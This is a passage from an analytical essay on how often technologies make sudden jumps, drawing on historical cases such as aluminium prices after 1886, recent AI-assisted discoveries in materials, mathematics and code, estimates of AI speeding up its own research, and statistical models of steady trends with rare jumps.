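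A researcher from AI Impacts objected that some of the categories were very broad. "Robotics" covers hundreds of technologies, so it could easily contain one jump even if jumps are rare. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow categories and found big jumps in 24% of each, although medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad group (29% against 10%). The same researcher compared the two studies and found that AI Impacts had examined seven of the technologies that Sempere listed as plausibly having a big jump, and had confirmed three. That is slightly more than the one in three Sempere had assumed, but seven cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

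Several verdicts look doubtful. Sempere listed the transistor as a possible big jump because of the MOSFET, the type that made integrated circuits practical. But the first MOSFETs were slower and less reliable than the transistors they eventually replaced, and the amount of computation a dollar could buy kept growing at about its old rate. Petroleum is on the list because its use took off around 1850, but wider use does not show that heating or lighting suddenly improved. Sempere admitted that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many, and suggested pooling several people's judgements. The 24% is therefore probably too high as an estimate for jumps in performance, and the 8% is a more defensible starting point.

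### Which measures jump

Records for a single feature jump far more often than overall performance does. AI Impacts sorted its trends by what they measured. The 16 that tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps each. The six that came close to measuring a product's purpose, such as cotton cleaned per person, averaged 0.3 jumps each, and none of those jumps exceeded a century of progress at the earlier rate. Only three trends approximated overall value, including costs, and none of them jumped.

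A technology can jump ahead on one measure without doing so on others. The first Atlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while the fastest ships took over a week to carry a message of any length. For short messages, the cable brought two thousand years' worth of progress. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, and the cable failed after about a month. Nuclear weapons brought the largest jump in explosive power for a given weight, but they were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same effect.

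One reason to expect this pattern is that engineers designing a whole product trade its features against each other, and customers rarely want one feature at the expense of all the others. When a customer suddenly does, as the German army did with the Paris Gun, the record for that feature can jump without any new knowledge. Christiano's argument about crowded fields also applies, since most engineers work on whatever customers care about most.

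The evidence on cost is thin, however. Old prices are hard to find, and Grace warns that her team could easily have missed jumps in value. For example, the price of books fell sharply after the invention of printing, but the earlier data are too poor to show whether that fall broke a trend.

### Aluminium after 1886

Aluminium is the best-known case of a material that suddenly became cheap. It is the most common metal in the Earth's crust, but it binds so tightly to oxygen that for decades chemists could extract it only with expensive potassium or sodium. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found that they could extract it by dissolving aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral salt, and passing an electric current through it.

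*Aluminum*, Plunkert's price history from the US Geological Survey, has no figures for 1888 to 1894. The American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum* and Distillations' *Aluminum* fill most of the gap.

| Year | Price per pound | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1859 | about $17 | Distillations |
| 1872 | $9.00 | Plunkert |
| 1887 | $8.00 | Plunkert |
| 1888 | $4.86 | American Chemical Society |
| 1891 | under $1 | Distillations |
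| 1893 | $0.78 | American Chemical Society |
| 1895 | $0.59 | Plunkert |
| 1898 | $0.31 | Plunkert |

From 1859 to 1887, the price fell by less than 3% a year. It then fell tenfold in six years and reached 59 cents in 1895, about 90 years earlier than it would have on the previous trend.

Other sources make the break look much smaller. The Science History Institute's *Paul Héroult and Charles M. Hall* puts the price at $12 before the early 1880s and says that improvements then cut it to $4, before Hall's process had any effect. If that fall took five years, the same rate of decline would have brought the price to roughly its actual 1895 level of 59 cents. The price had also collapsed earlier, from about $545 a pound for the first laboratory samples to $90 after a new chemical method in 1854, according to the *Mining Engineering* article *Aluminum* (1987). A forecaster who fitted a curve to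 the whole series might have seen the decline in the 1890s as fairly rapid but not unusual.

The timing depended partly on the price of electricity. Robert Bunsen had probably made a little aluminium with electric current in 1854, and chemists had known since 1859 that cryolite dissolves the oxide, according to Distillations. But electricity was expensive because batteries consumed costly zinc. Commercial dynamos made it cheap in the 1870s and 1880s, and two 22-year-olds who had never met then found the same process within months of each other. An observer who knew the chemistry and watched the price of electricity could reasonably have expected a discovery like this.

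Aluminum's use took longer to change than its price. American output grew from little more than 100 pounds in 1884 to a million pounds in 1895, but manufacturers distrusted the unfamiliar metal. According to the American Chemical Society, Hall's company had to make products such as a cast tea kettle to show them what aluminum could do. Cheaper AI computing would probably spread faster, because it already has buyers and many of them want more than they can get.

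### How closely AI resembles the cases that jumped

In some ways AI progress seems unlikely to jump. Developers invest huge sums in general capability, which is what their customers pay for, and its trend has been fairly regular. Trends that stayed linear or exponential throughout were about half as likely to jump as those that switched between the two. The two AI trends that AI Impacts studied did not jump. Chess programs improved so steadily from 1984 to 2018 that a result four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, which made neural networks famous in 2012, was only a few years ahead of the trend in image recognition, though the competition it won had only two earlier years of results for comparison.

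The causes of past jumps could still apply to AI. A new computing device based on unfamiliar physics could produce a jump like those from nuclear weapons and the superconductor YBCO, although no known candidate has shown such a gain in a complete system. A single developer could also spend far more than usual on one very large model, much as the Great Eastern was built far larger than earlier ships. The cost of training the largest models grows about 3.5-fold a year, so a training run that cost ten times what the trend predicted would be about 1.8 years early, whether or not it earned the money back.

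Thresholds are the most likely cause of a jump in AI, because much of the work people want from AI requires many steps in a row. If a system gets one step in twenty wrong and cannot recover, it finishes a hundred-step task 0.6% of the time. At one error in a thousand steps, it finishes 90% of the time. The error rate might fall smoothly for years while the system remains useless for the task, just as aircraft speeds rose for years before anyone could fly the Atlantic. Forecasters can watch for this kind of jump by measuring the error rate per step as well as the success rate on the whole task.

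AI differs from the historical cases mainly in its speed. Each event in the table below beat the previous record or price by some factor, and the table shows how long effective compute would take to increase by the same factor if it grows 30-fold a year. The quantities are very different, so only the sizes of the gains are comparable.

| Event | Gain | Years on its own trend | Time at 30-fold a year |
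|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2,250-fold | about 7,000 | 2.3 years |
| Intercontinental missile | 35-fold | about 500 | 1 year |
| Aluminium, 1887–1893 | 10-fold | up to about 80 | 8 months |
| Great Eastern | 5-fold | about 400 | 6 months |
| Transatlantic flight | 4-fold | 351 | 5 months |
| YBCO | 3-fold | 140 | 4 months |

The tenfold fall in aluminium prices over six years would be ordinary in computing. It equals a 1.47-fold improvement each year, almost exactly the rate at which AI chips have recently been improving per dollar. The historical rate of one century-sized jump per thousand years is therefore of little use for forecasting AI, where a century of progress at the current rate would be an impossibly large gain. A forecaster of AI needs to know how often technologies improve by a factor of ten or a thousand in one step, whatever their earlier pace. Grace lists the distribution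 of step sizes, including small ones, among the questions her team had not yet answered.

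## Whether AI-driven research makes discoveries more frequent

The historical rates of jumps come from a time when people did nearly all research. Those rates are a guide to the future only while research is done the same way, and AI now helps develop the materials, chips and algorithms that determine its own cost. So far, AI has greatly increased the number of mathematical proofs and candidate materials and has found many small savings in software, but it has not produced a large, confirmed fall in its own cost.

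### Materials

In November 2023 Google DeepMind published GNoME, a neural network that predicts which crystals would be stable. The team altered known crystals to generate candidates, used the network to pick the promising ones, checked those with quantum-mechanical calculations, and trained the network on the results. After several rounds they had 2.2 million new structures and classed 381,000 of them as stable, meaning roughly that the crystal would not lower its energy by breaking up into other compounds. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures.

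The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, tried to automate the next stage. Software chose the recipes, robots mixed and heated the powders, and X-ray measurements showed what had formed. In the same month, its team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

Critics disputed both results. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's X-ray data and concluded in 2024 that it had made no new materials. They judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which different elements share positions at random. The predictions had assumed that the elements were arranged in a fixed order. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

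Even if every GNoME prediction were right, one A-Lab making 58 attempts every 17 days would need about 300 years to test all 381,000.

Later projects have aimed at useful properties as well as stability. In January 2025 Microsoft published MatterGen, which proposes materials with a requested property. Its partners made one, a tantalum chromium oxide, and measured its stiffness at 169 gigapascals against a target of 200. The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that this compound was already known and had been in MatterGen's training data. An MIT system called CRESt had a stronger result that year. In three months it explored more than 900 mixtures, ran 3,500 electrochemical tests and found a fuel-cell catalyst with 9.3 times the power per dollar of pure palladium. That gain is for one component, and pure palladium is an expensive baseline. DeepMind then announced an automated laboratory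 in Britain, due to open in 2026, with superconductors among its targets.

### Mathematics

AI has changed the pace of discovery most clearly in mathematics. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said finding all ten solutions cost roughly $2,000. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and an average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

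Checking the manuscripts has gone much more slowly. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* adds that it revised 14 others. Those 17 are only 2.4% of the 722 released, but nobody has yet read most of the rest closely. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, some possibly serious, among the proofs without Lean versions.

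A Lean check verifies only the statement and proof written in the code. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion, did not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

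Most of this work has no bearing on the cost of AI, but one result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the computation in a neural network. The textbook method needs about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices, and the best known exponent before October was about 2.37. The catalogue *OpenAI Math* (2026) lists a proof that the exponent is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The exponent describes only how the work grows as matrices become very large, so the proof doesn't imply a thousandfold saving for matrices with 10,000 rows, even though n³ is then 10¹² and n^2.25 is 10⁹. Methods with low exponents usually have so much overhead that simpler ones are faster at any practical size. As NDTV's *OpenAI Model Cracks Math Problem That Stumped Scientists For 57 Years* explains, the finding will not suddenly make AI tools faster.

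In November OpenAI claimed to have proved that no exact method for multiplying matrices can have an exponent below 9/4. If the proof is correct, AI has ruled out one imaginable breakthrough, a method that needs hardly more work than writing down the answer. The claim is still unsettled. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims must be wrong.

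A discovery can also sit in a paper until a reader notices it. Ryan Williams of MIT and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that an intermediate step in the November paper would settle a question about logic circuits that had been open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. Nobody has fully verified that step either.

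Some of the results may be less original than they first appeared. Scientific American reported that the key step in one of OpenAI's results combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Combining known ideas can still produce a large gain, as it did with aluminium in 1886.

### Code and chips

DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, has produced measured savings in AI computing. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. DeepMind reported that a scheduling rule found this way recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Another change made an important piece of matrix-multiplication code 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini, Google's main language model, by 1%. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming Google chip and found a way to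 multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49.

These savings are worth a lot of money to Google but are tiny compared with the overall growth in algorithmic efficiency. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, a 1% saving equals about two days of progress.

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun allows a more direct comparison with human researchers. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4.4% each. METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% of speed-up, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on the record of March 2026, and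 they made only small contributions.

How much small gains matter depends on where progress comes from. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), attributes past efficiency gains largely to many small changes. If that is right, AI agents that find such changes with few resources could steepen the whole trend without causing a jump. Gundlach and colleagues, however, attribute most of the gain to two changes whose benefits grow with scale, and nobody has shown that AI can find more changes of that kind.

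### The overall speed of AI research

Anthropic's system card of September 2026 reports no sustained doubling of the company's rate of progress that it can attribute to AI. This does not rule out a smaller effect.

Staff estimates and activity figures suggest a larger change. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several. Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code each engineer merged per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen at about the same rate since late 2024. AI help may have made up for research getting harder, or the extra code may have contributed little.

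Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They set the first to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year. For the third, they estimate that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points to the Epoch index, or 6.5 points per unit of natural logarithm. One extra point therefore requires about 15% more efficiency (1 ÷ 6.5), and so about 15% more research effort. The loop sustains itself only if each point makes AI useful enough to supply that extra effort.

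To estimate the actual figure, they spread the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's engineers over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That gives about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), so they conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening. They think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% per point.

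The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency and research effort grow. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, as Epoch estimates, and research effort still grows threefold, the threshold falls to about 9%. If efficiency grows tenfold, another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the threshold falls to 7%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold, and OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Two members of Cunningham's team, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

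Discoveries could also become more frequent without a self-sustaining loop. If AI made research 50% more productive and then stopped improving, large discoveries might come more often from then on, even though progress would not keep accelerating.

### Why more candidates need not mean more breakthroughs

The number of useful discoveries depends on how many candidates researchers can test and how many of those work:

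discoveries per year = candidates tested per year × share of tested candidates that work

A longer list of candidates does not by itself increase the number of tests or the share that succeed. If a laboratory can test 1,000 materials a year and one in 10,000 is useful, it will find a useful one every ten years on average, whether it chooses at random from a list of 100,000 or 100 million. AI helps if it predicts usefulness well enough to raise the success rate, or if robots allow more tests. GNoME mainly lengthened the list of stable crystals, and a stable crystal may still be useless in a chip or a battery.

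Testing more candidates can also bring diminishing returns. If their quality follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of a million about 4.9. Running a thousand times as many tests increases the best candidate's lead over the average by only about half. The gain could be far larger if the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that exceptional candidates are more common than a bell curve predicts. The same robots might therefore transform one field and do little for another.

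After testing, a new device takes years to move from the laboratory to the factory. If that delay is fixed, it postpones the device's effect but does not make breakthroughs rarer. Limited capacity does make them rarer, because extra laboratory successes will wait in a queue if only a few chip factories can try out unfamiliar materials.

Researchers can develop new algorithms without a factory, but they need expensive chips to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10%. AI agents can write more experiments than a company has chips to run. The shortage is worst for methods whose advantage appears only at large scale.

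AI may also exhaust the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If the robot can reach only the low branches, the harvest speeds up at first and then slows down once they are bare. Similarly, a piece of code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, however many agents work on it. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt", and expect it first in tasks where answers are easy to check. Checking is much easier in mathematics and code optimisation than in making a new semiconductor.

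### What would show that the arrival rate has risen

The arrival rate is the chance per year of a jump of a stated kind, so evidence that it has risen must consist of jumps, not counts of manuscripts, crystals or lines of code. Several confirmed jumps arriving faster than before would be convincing, for example tenfold drops in the price of computing or tenfold gains in algorithmic efficiency at full scale. If such jumps used to come once a decade on average, the chance of at least one in any three years would still be 26%, so a single jump would prove little. The chance of two or more would be under 4%, and of three or more about 0.4%.

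The count would also have to allow for growth in research. The leading AI companies have increased their staff twofold to threefold a year, and their chips by about as much, which could make discoveries more frequent even without help from AI. To separate the two causes, a company could give similar teams the same computing budget and randomly assign the newest AI model to some of them. If those teams produced more improvements that survived a full-sized training run, AI would probably be the reason.

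Such trials could give a warning before any jumps appear. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that AI research can begin to amplify itself before progress visibly speeds up, and that progress can be rapid without such amplification. It recommends measuring how much each AI system helps to build its successor, how long each development cycle takes, and how quickly further progress becomes harder. Companies hold most of the data needed. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public figures on how much the leading developers spend running AI for their own research.

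## Statistical models of steady progress and rare jumps

When a technology gets cheaper, its cost usually falls by a fairly steady percentage each year, with some noise. A simple statistical model of this pattern forecasts ordinary technologies well, but it assigns almost no probability to a sudden tenfold gain. A forecaster can easily add rare jumps to the model, but estimating their frequency and size is much harder because a short record contains few or none.

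### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, modelled the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. They worked with the natural logarithm of cost, which turns a steady percentage fall into a straight line. If y_t is the log of cost in year t, then

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + ε_t

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper. The shock, ε_t, is a random amount from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K. For solar modules, μ was −0.10 and K was 0.15, so the price fell about 10% in a typical year. Under the model, the price would fall by more than 22% or rise by more than 5% in roughly a third of years.

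Shocks in this random walk model are permanent. Each year's change starts from the current cost, so the shocks add up. The more common method fits a straight line to the logs of the costs and treats each year's departure from it as temporary, so the cost should soon return to the line.

To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the latest cost and extended the average change over the past m years. The expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², is

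(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Inside the brackets, τ comes from future shocks and τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. The fraction in front allows for error in the estimate of K and is close to 1 unless the record is very short. Drift error contributes more than the shocks whenever the forecast horizon is longer than the record. With five past changes and a 20-year horizon, for example, the bracket is 20 + 80, so four-fifths of the squared error comes from not knowing the drift.

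Solar power makes a good worked example. A module cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and Farmer and Lafond had 33 past changes to work with. For 2030, τ is 17 and the central forecast is

$0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15

The term in brackets is 17 + 17²/33 ≈ 25.8, so the typical error in the log of the price is 0.15 × √25.8 ≈ 0.76. The 95% range therefore runs from 3 cents to 67 cents, a factor of about 4.5 in either direction.

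### How well the model forecast past costs

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, including transistors, polyester and beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. They then forecast each technology's costs from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the previous five yearly changes. This gave 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs. The squared errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicted, but they were about twice as large.

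Autocorrelation, the tendency of one year's shock to carry over into the next, could account for the difference. Farmer and Lafond replaced ε_t with v_t + θv_(t−1), where v is a fresh random amount each year and θ is the share that carries over. With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors well at almost every horizon. For solar modules in 2030, this carryover raises the typical error from 0.76 to 1.03 and the chance that modules cost more than in 2013 from about 1% to 5%.

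The value of 0.63 is hard to interpret, because the average over the individual series was only about 0.25. The higher value may reflect something else, such as drifts that change over time. But Farmer and Lafond's forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 yearly changes they tried, as expected if drifts were constant. They concluded that most of their series were too short to show whether the model was correctly specified.

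Several of the 53 series contain structural breaks, where the trend changes. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks but left them in the data, so the measured errors include the breaks' effect. They concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to prevent forecasting. The test was somewhat easier than real forecasting because they chose the technologies using the whole record, whereas a forecaster at the time would not have known which ones would keep improving.

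Other methods have not done much better. Wright's law, the main alternative, predicts cost from the total number of units ever produced instead of from time. According to *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026), tests on about 60 technologies found that both rules beat several other methods. But *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so using both gives little protection against a surprise.

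Farmer and Lafond expected that data on production, research and patents would improve forecasts. In a related test, *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) made 2,393 predictions about whether the best performance of various technologies would advance in a given year between 2005 and 2023. In most years, four measures of past records gave more accurate predictions alone than with twenty added indicators about the products on the market.

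The 53 series, which contain about 950 yearly changes, also give a rough idea of how rare large, sudden falls in cost are. Given the values of K that Farmer and Lafond report, a tenfold fall within one year could have occurred in only two of the series, DNA sequencing and DRAM memory chips. It did occur in DNA sequencing, where new machines cut the cost of reading a human genome roughly 20-fold between late 2007 and late 2008. In the model, this fall counts as ordinary noise, and DNA sequencing has by far the largest K of any technology, 0.83. One or two cases in 950 imply a rate of 0.1% to 0.2% a year for ordinary technologies.

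### Adding a jump term

A forecaster can allow for jumps explicitly by adding a second kind of random change. Written for efficiency, so that progress is positive, the model becomes

log efficiency next year = log efficiency this year + g + ε + J

where g is the usual yearly growth. J is zero in most years, but with probability λ, the arrival rate, a jump multiplies efficiency by a random factor k, and J equals ln k.

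If the yearly chance of a jump, λ, is constant and jumps are independent, the chance of at least one jump in T years is 1 − (1 − λ)^T. With λ = 2%, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Sempere chose the 2% rate for AI on the assumption that it jumps at some point. That rate is well above the rate of tenfold falls in the 53 cost series, but a tenfold gain equals fewer years of normal progress in AI than in those series.

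Suppose a technology has grown steadily for 20 years with a K of 0.1. The typical error in a ten-year forecast from the random walk is then 0.1 × √(10 + 10²/20) ≈ 0.39, and the model gives about a 1 in 4,000 chance of ending up at least five times above the forecast. But if there had always been a 2% chance each year of a tenfold jump, the true chance would be about 18%. Jumps also raise the average outcome well above the typical one. Although no jump occurs in 82% of cases, the other 18% raise average efficiency after ten years to 5.2 times what it would otherwise be (1.18^10, since each year has a 2% chance of adding 900%).

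Twenty years of smooth progress are weak evidence against the possibility of rare jumps. If the chance of a jump each year is λ = 2%, the chance of seeing none in 20 years is 0.98^20, or about 67%.

| Yearly chance of a jump | At least one jump in 10 years | No jumps in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 82% |
| 2% | 18% | 67% |
| 5% | 40% | 36% |
| 10% | 65% | 12% |

A forecaster who starts out thinking that a 2% annual chance of a jump and no chance of one are equally likely should still give the 2% rate a 40% probability after 20 years without a jump. Under the usual statistical standard, a rate is rejected if it would give the observed record less than a 5% chance. By that standard, 20 years without a jump rule out only annual rates above 14%, and ruling out a 2% rate would take nearly 150 such years. Forecasters can get that many years of data by pooling technologies, but the result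 applies to AI only if AI jumps about as often as the technologies in the pool.

Economists have used models of this kind to study when a firm should buy a new technology and when it should wait for a better one. *Optimal Timing of Technology Adoption* (Farzin, Huisman and Kort, 1998) treats both the timing and the size of improvements as uncertain. Most later models kept λ constant, according to *Optimal technology adoption when the arrival rate of new technologies changes* (Hagspiel, Huisman and Nunes, 2015). A constant λ makes a jump as likely in the year after a breakthrough as after decades without one. The 2015 paper instead lets λ switch to a new value if no further improvement arrives within a certain period. This suits discoveries that open up a new field, such as the first copper-oxide superconductor in 1986, which was followed by further records within a year or two.

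### Where large jumps could come from

Search models of invention are meant to explain λ and the size of the jumps, which the jump model takes as given. *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum 1997) treats each new idea as a random draw from a distribution of possible techniques. Producers use the best technique found so far, so progress happens only when a new draw is better.

How often new records occur does not depend on the distribution of the draws. After n independent draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest is a record is 1/n. Adding up these chances gives an average of about ln n + 0.58 records in n draws, or 7.5 in a thousand and 14.4 in a million. Each new record therefore typically takes more attempts than the last. Kortum used this to explain why American inventors obtained roughly the same number of patents each year for decades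 while the number of researchers rose sharply.

The size of the records does depend on the distribution, especially its upper tail. In an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^(−x). In a Pareto distribution, which has a heavy tail, it is x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent and a lower α means a heavier tail. The table compares the two distributions after a million draws from each, with α = 2 for the Pareto.

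| | Thin tail (exponential) | Heavy tail (Pareto, α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical best draw so far | 14 | 1,000 |
| Average gain from a new record | 7% | 100% |
| Chance that a new record at least doubles the old one | 1 in a million | 1 in 4 |
| Chance that it is at least ten times better | practically zero | 1 in 100 |

A researcher who knew only how often records had been broken could not tell these two cases apart. With a thin tail, each new record beats the old one by the same absolute amount on average, so the percentage gains also shrink as the record rises. Kortum (1994) proved in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* that only a Pareto distribution keeps the percentage gains the same size however high the record rises.

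A heavy tail in this mathematical sense need not produce large leaps. In Kortum's model, productivity grows at 1/α times the growth rate of accumulated research, and he notes that estimates of this ratio for industry are generally below 0.1, which implies an α above 10. At α = 10, the average new record improves on the previous best by 11%, about one in 1,000 doubles it, and one in ten billion is ten times as high. Under the model, progress in ordinary industries would then be almost perfectly steady.

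AI algorithms seem to improve far more in response to research. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 1 for the return to research corresponds to α = 1 in Kortum's model, which means one record in ten is at least ten times better than the last. If accumulated research triples each year, records arrive at a rate of ln 3, or about 1.1 a year, so the chance of a leap at least that large is around 10% a year.

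That figure is probably much too high, because the calculation treats all of AI training as a single technique. Developers combine many partly separate methods, so a leap in one improves the whole system by less. Kortum's model averages over many products, so leaps in some offset slow progress in others. The size of any overall leap therefore depends on whether a single invention can replace most of the system at once, as the Transformer largely did.

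The links between a technology's parts also affect how quickly it improves. In the search model of *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009), changing one part of a design means changing the parts connected to it, and the new versions may be worse. Average cost is proportional to the number of attempts raised to the power −1/(dγ), where d measures how many parts are linked and γ measures how hard each part is to improve. With γ = 1, ten times as many attempts cut the cost tenfold if every part is independent (d = 1), but only about twofold if d = 3.

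### Steady growth from combining ideas

Fast exponential progress does not require a heavy tail. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) supposes that new ideas are combinations of existing ingredients. If each ingredient can be in or out of a recipe, N ingredients give 2^N recipes, so twenty ingredients give about a million recipes and forty give about a trillion. If recipe quality follows an exponential distribution, the typical best draw is the logarithm of the number of draws, so going from twenty ingredients to forty raises it from about 14 to 28. Doubling the ingredients doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage each year, the quality of the best recipe grows by the same percentage, through a rapidly growing number of small improvements.

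The two explanations make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's version, ideas come from a Pareto distribution, and a constant number of record-breaking ideas each year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's thin-tailed version, the yearly number has to keep rising because each improvement is small. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits Kortum's version. But they received 186,000 in 2019. Jones calculates that if Kortum were right, the rise in all American patents would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, and growth did not increase by anything close to that. A separate count of "breakthrough" patents, based on how new their text was and how much later patents resembled it, rose more than 20-fold over a century.

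This evidence favours small steps, but not conclusively. Changes in the law may have made patents easier to get, and the count of breakthrough patents was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. Patents from the whole economy are also weak evidence about the tail in any one field. Jones also found that progress is sensitive to the exact shape of the distribution. With a lognormal distribution, whose tail is somewhat heavier than the exponential's, the same growth in ingredients makes progress accelerate.

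### What the models assume about AI

For forecasts of a few years, constant drift is the random walk's weakest assumption, because the pace of AI progress has already changed. The slope of Epoch AI's capability index nearly doubled in 2024. The current drift is also uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency in language models grows about threefold a year, but says that studies cannot rule out any rate from twofold to sixfold. Over five years, twofold growth multiplies efficiency by 32 and sixfold growth by 7,776. These results differ by a factor of 243, which is more than the combined effect of two tenfold jumps.

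The drift could also rise as AI takes over more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) simulated this with computing power and human labour held fixed, and 49% of the runs produced self-sustaining acceleration. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether this happens, more than all the other inputs combined.

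Progress could also slow. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits AI capability with S-shaped curves, one for ordinary models and another for reasoning. Each curve levels off, so overall progress stalls unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning arrives. If this is right, the steady trend is made up of occasional breakthroughs. The S-shape fitted best of the three shapes the paper tried, but it had few models to fit, and the prediction of a plateau is built into the method. Epoch's index has stayed close to its trend since the paper appeared in February.

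Progress also tends to be noisier in technologies that improve faster. Farmer and Lafond found that the noise, K, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in logs. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, K is about 0.86. Efficiency would then have about an 11% chance of being at least tenfold above trend after five years, assuming no separate jumps and an exactly known drift. This estimate extrapolates slightly beyond DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving of the 53 technologies in their data, and only a handful of the others improved nearly that fast.

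λ is the least certain number in the jump model because AI's own record is too short to measure it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives an example of how little warning past scores may give of a jump. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, an early puzzle test, rose slowly from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024 and then suddenly to 87.5%, although single tests exaggerate jumps in general capability. The model also assumes that growth returns to its old rate after a jump. That did not happen after the first reasoning models, so a better model of AI would let a jump change the drift too.

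Search models allow large leaps, but they assume that researchers always draw from the same distribution. Kortum left out the possibility that a success creates general knowledge and improves the ideas still to be found, and he suggested adding it in later work. Jones also assumes that draws are independent, though recipes that share most ingredients probably perform similarly. For the largest jumps, the fixed distribution is a bigger weakness than the independence assumption. Chemists could have tested explosives for another thousand years and learned the distribution of their results very precisely without finding any sign of nuclear fission.

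## Why unknown discoveries resist prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods. If he was right, AI forecasters cannot say what the next great discovery will be. They might still estimate how often such discoveries come, but the historical record is a poor guide even to that.

### Popper's argument

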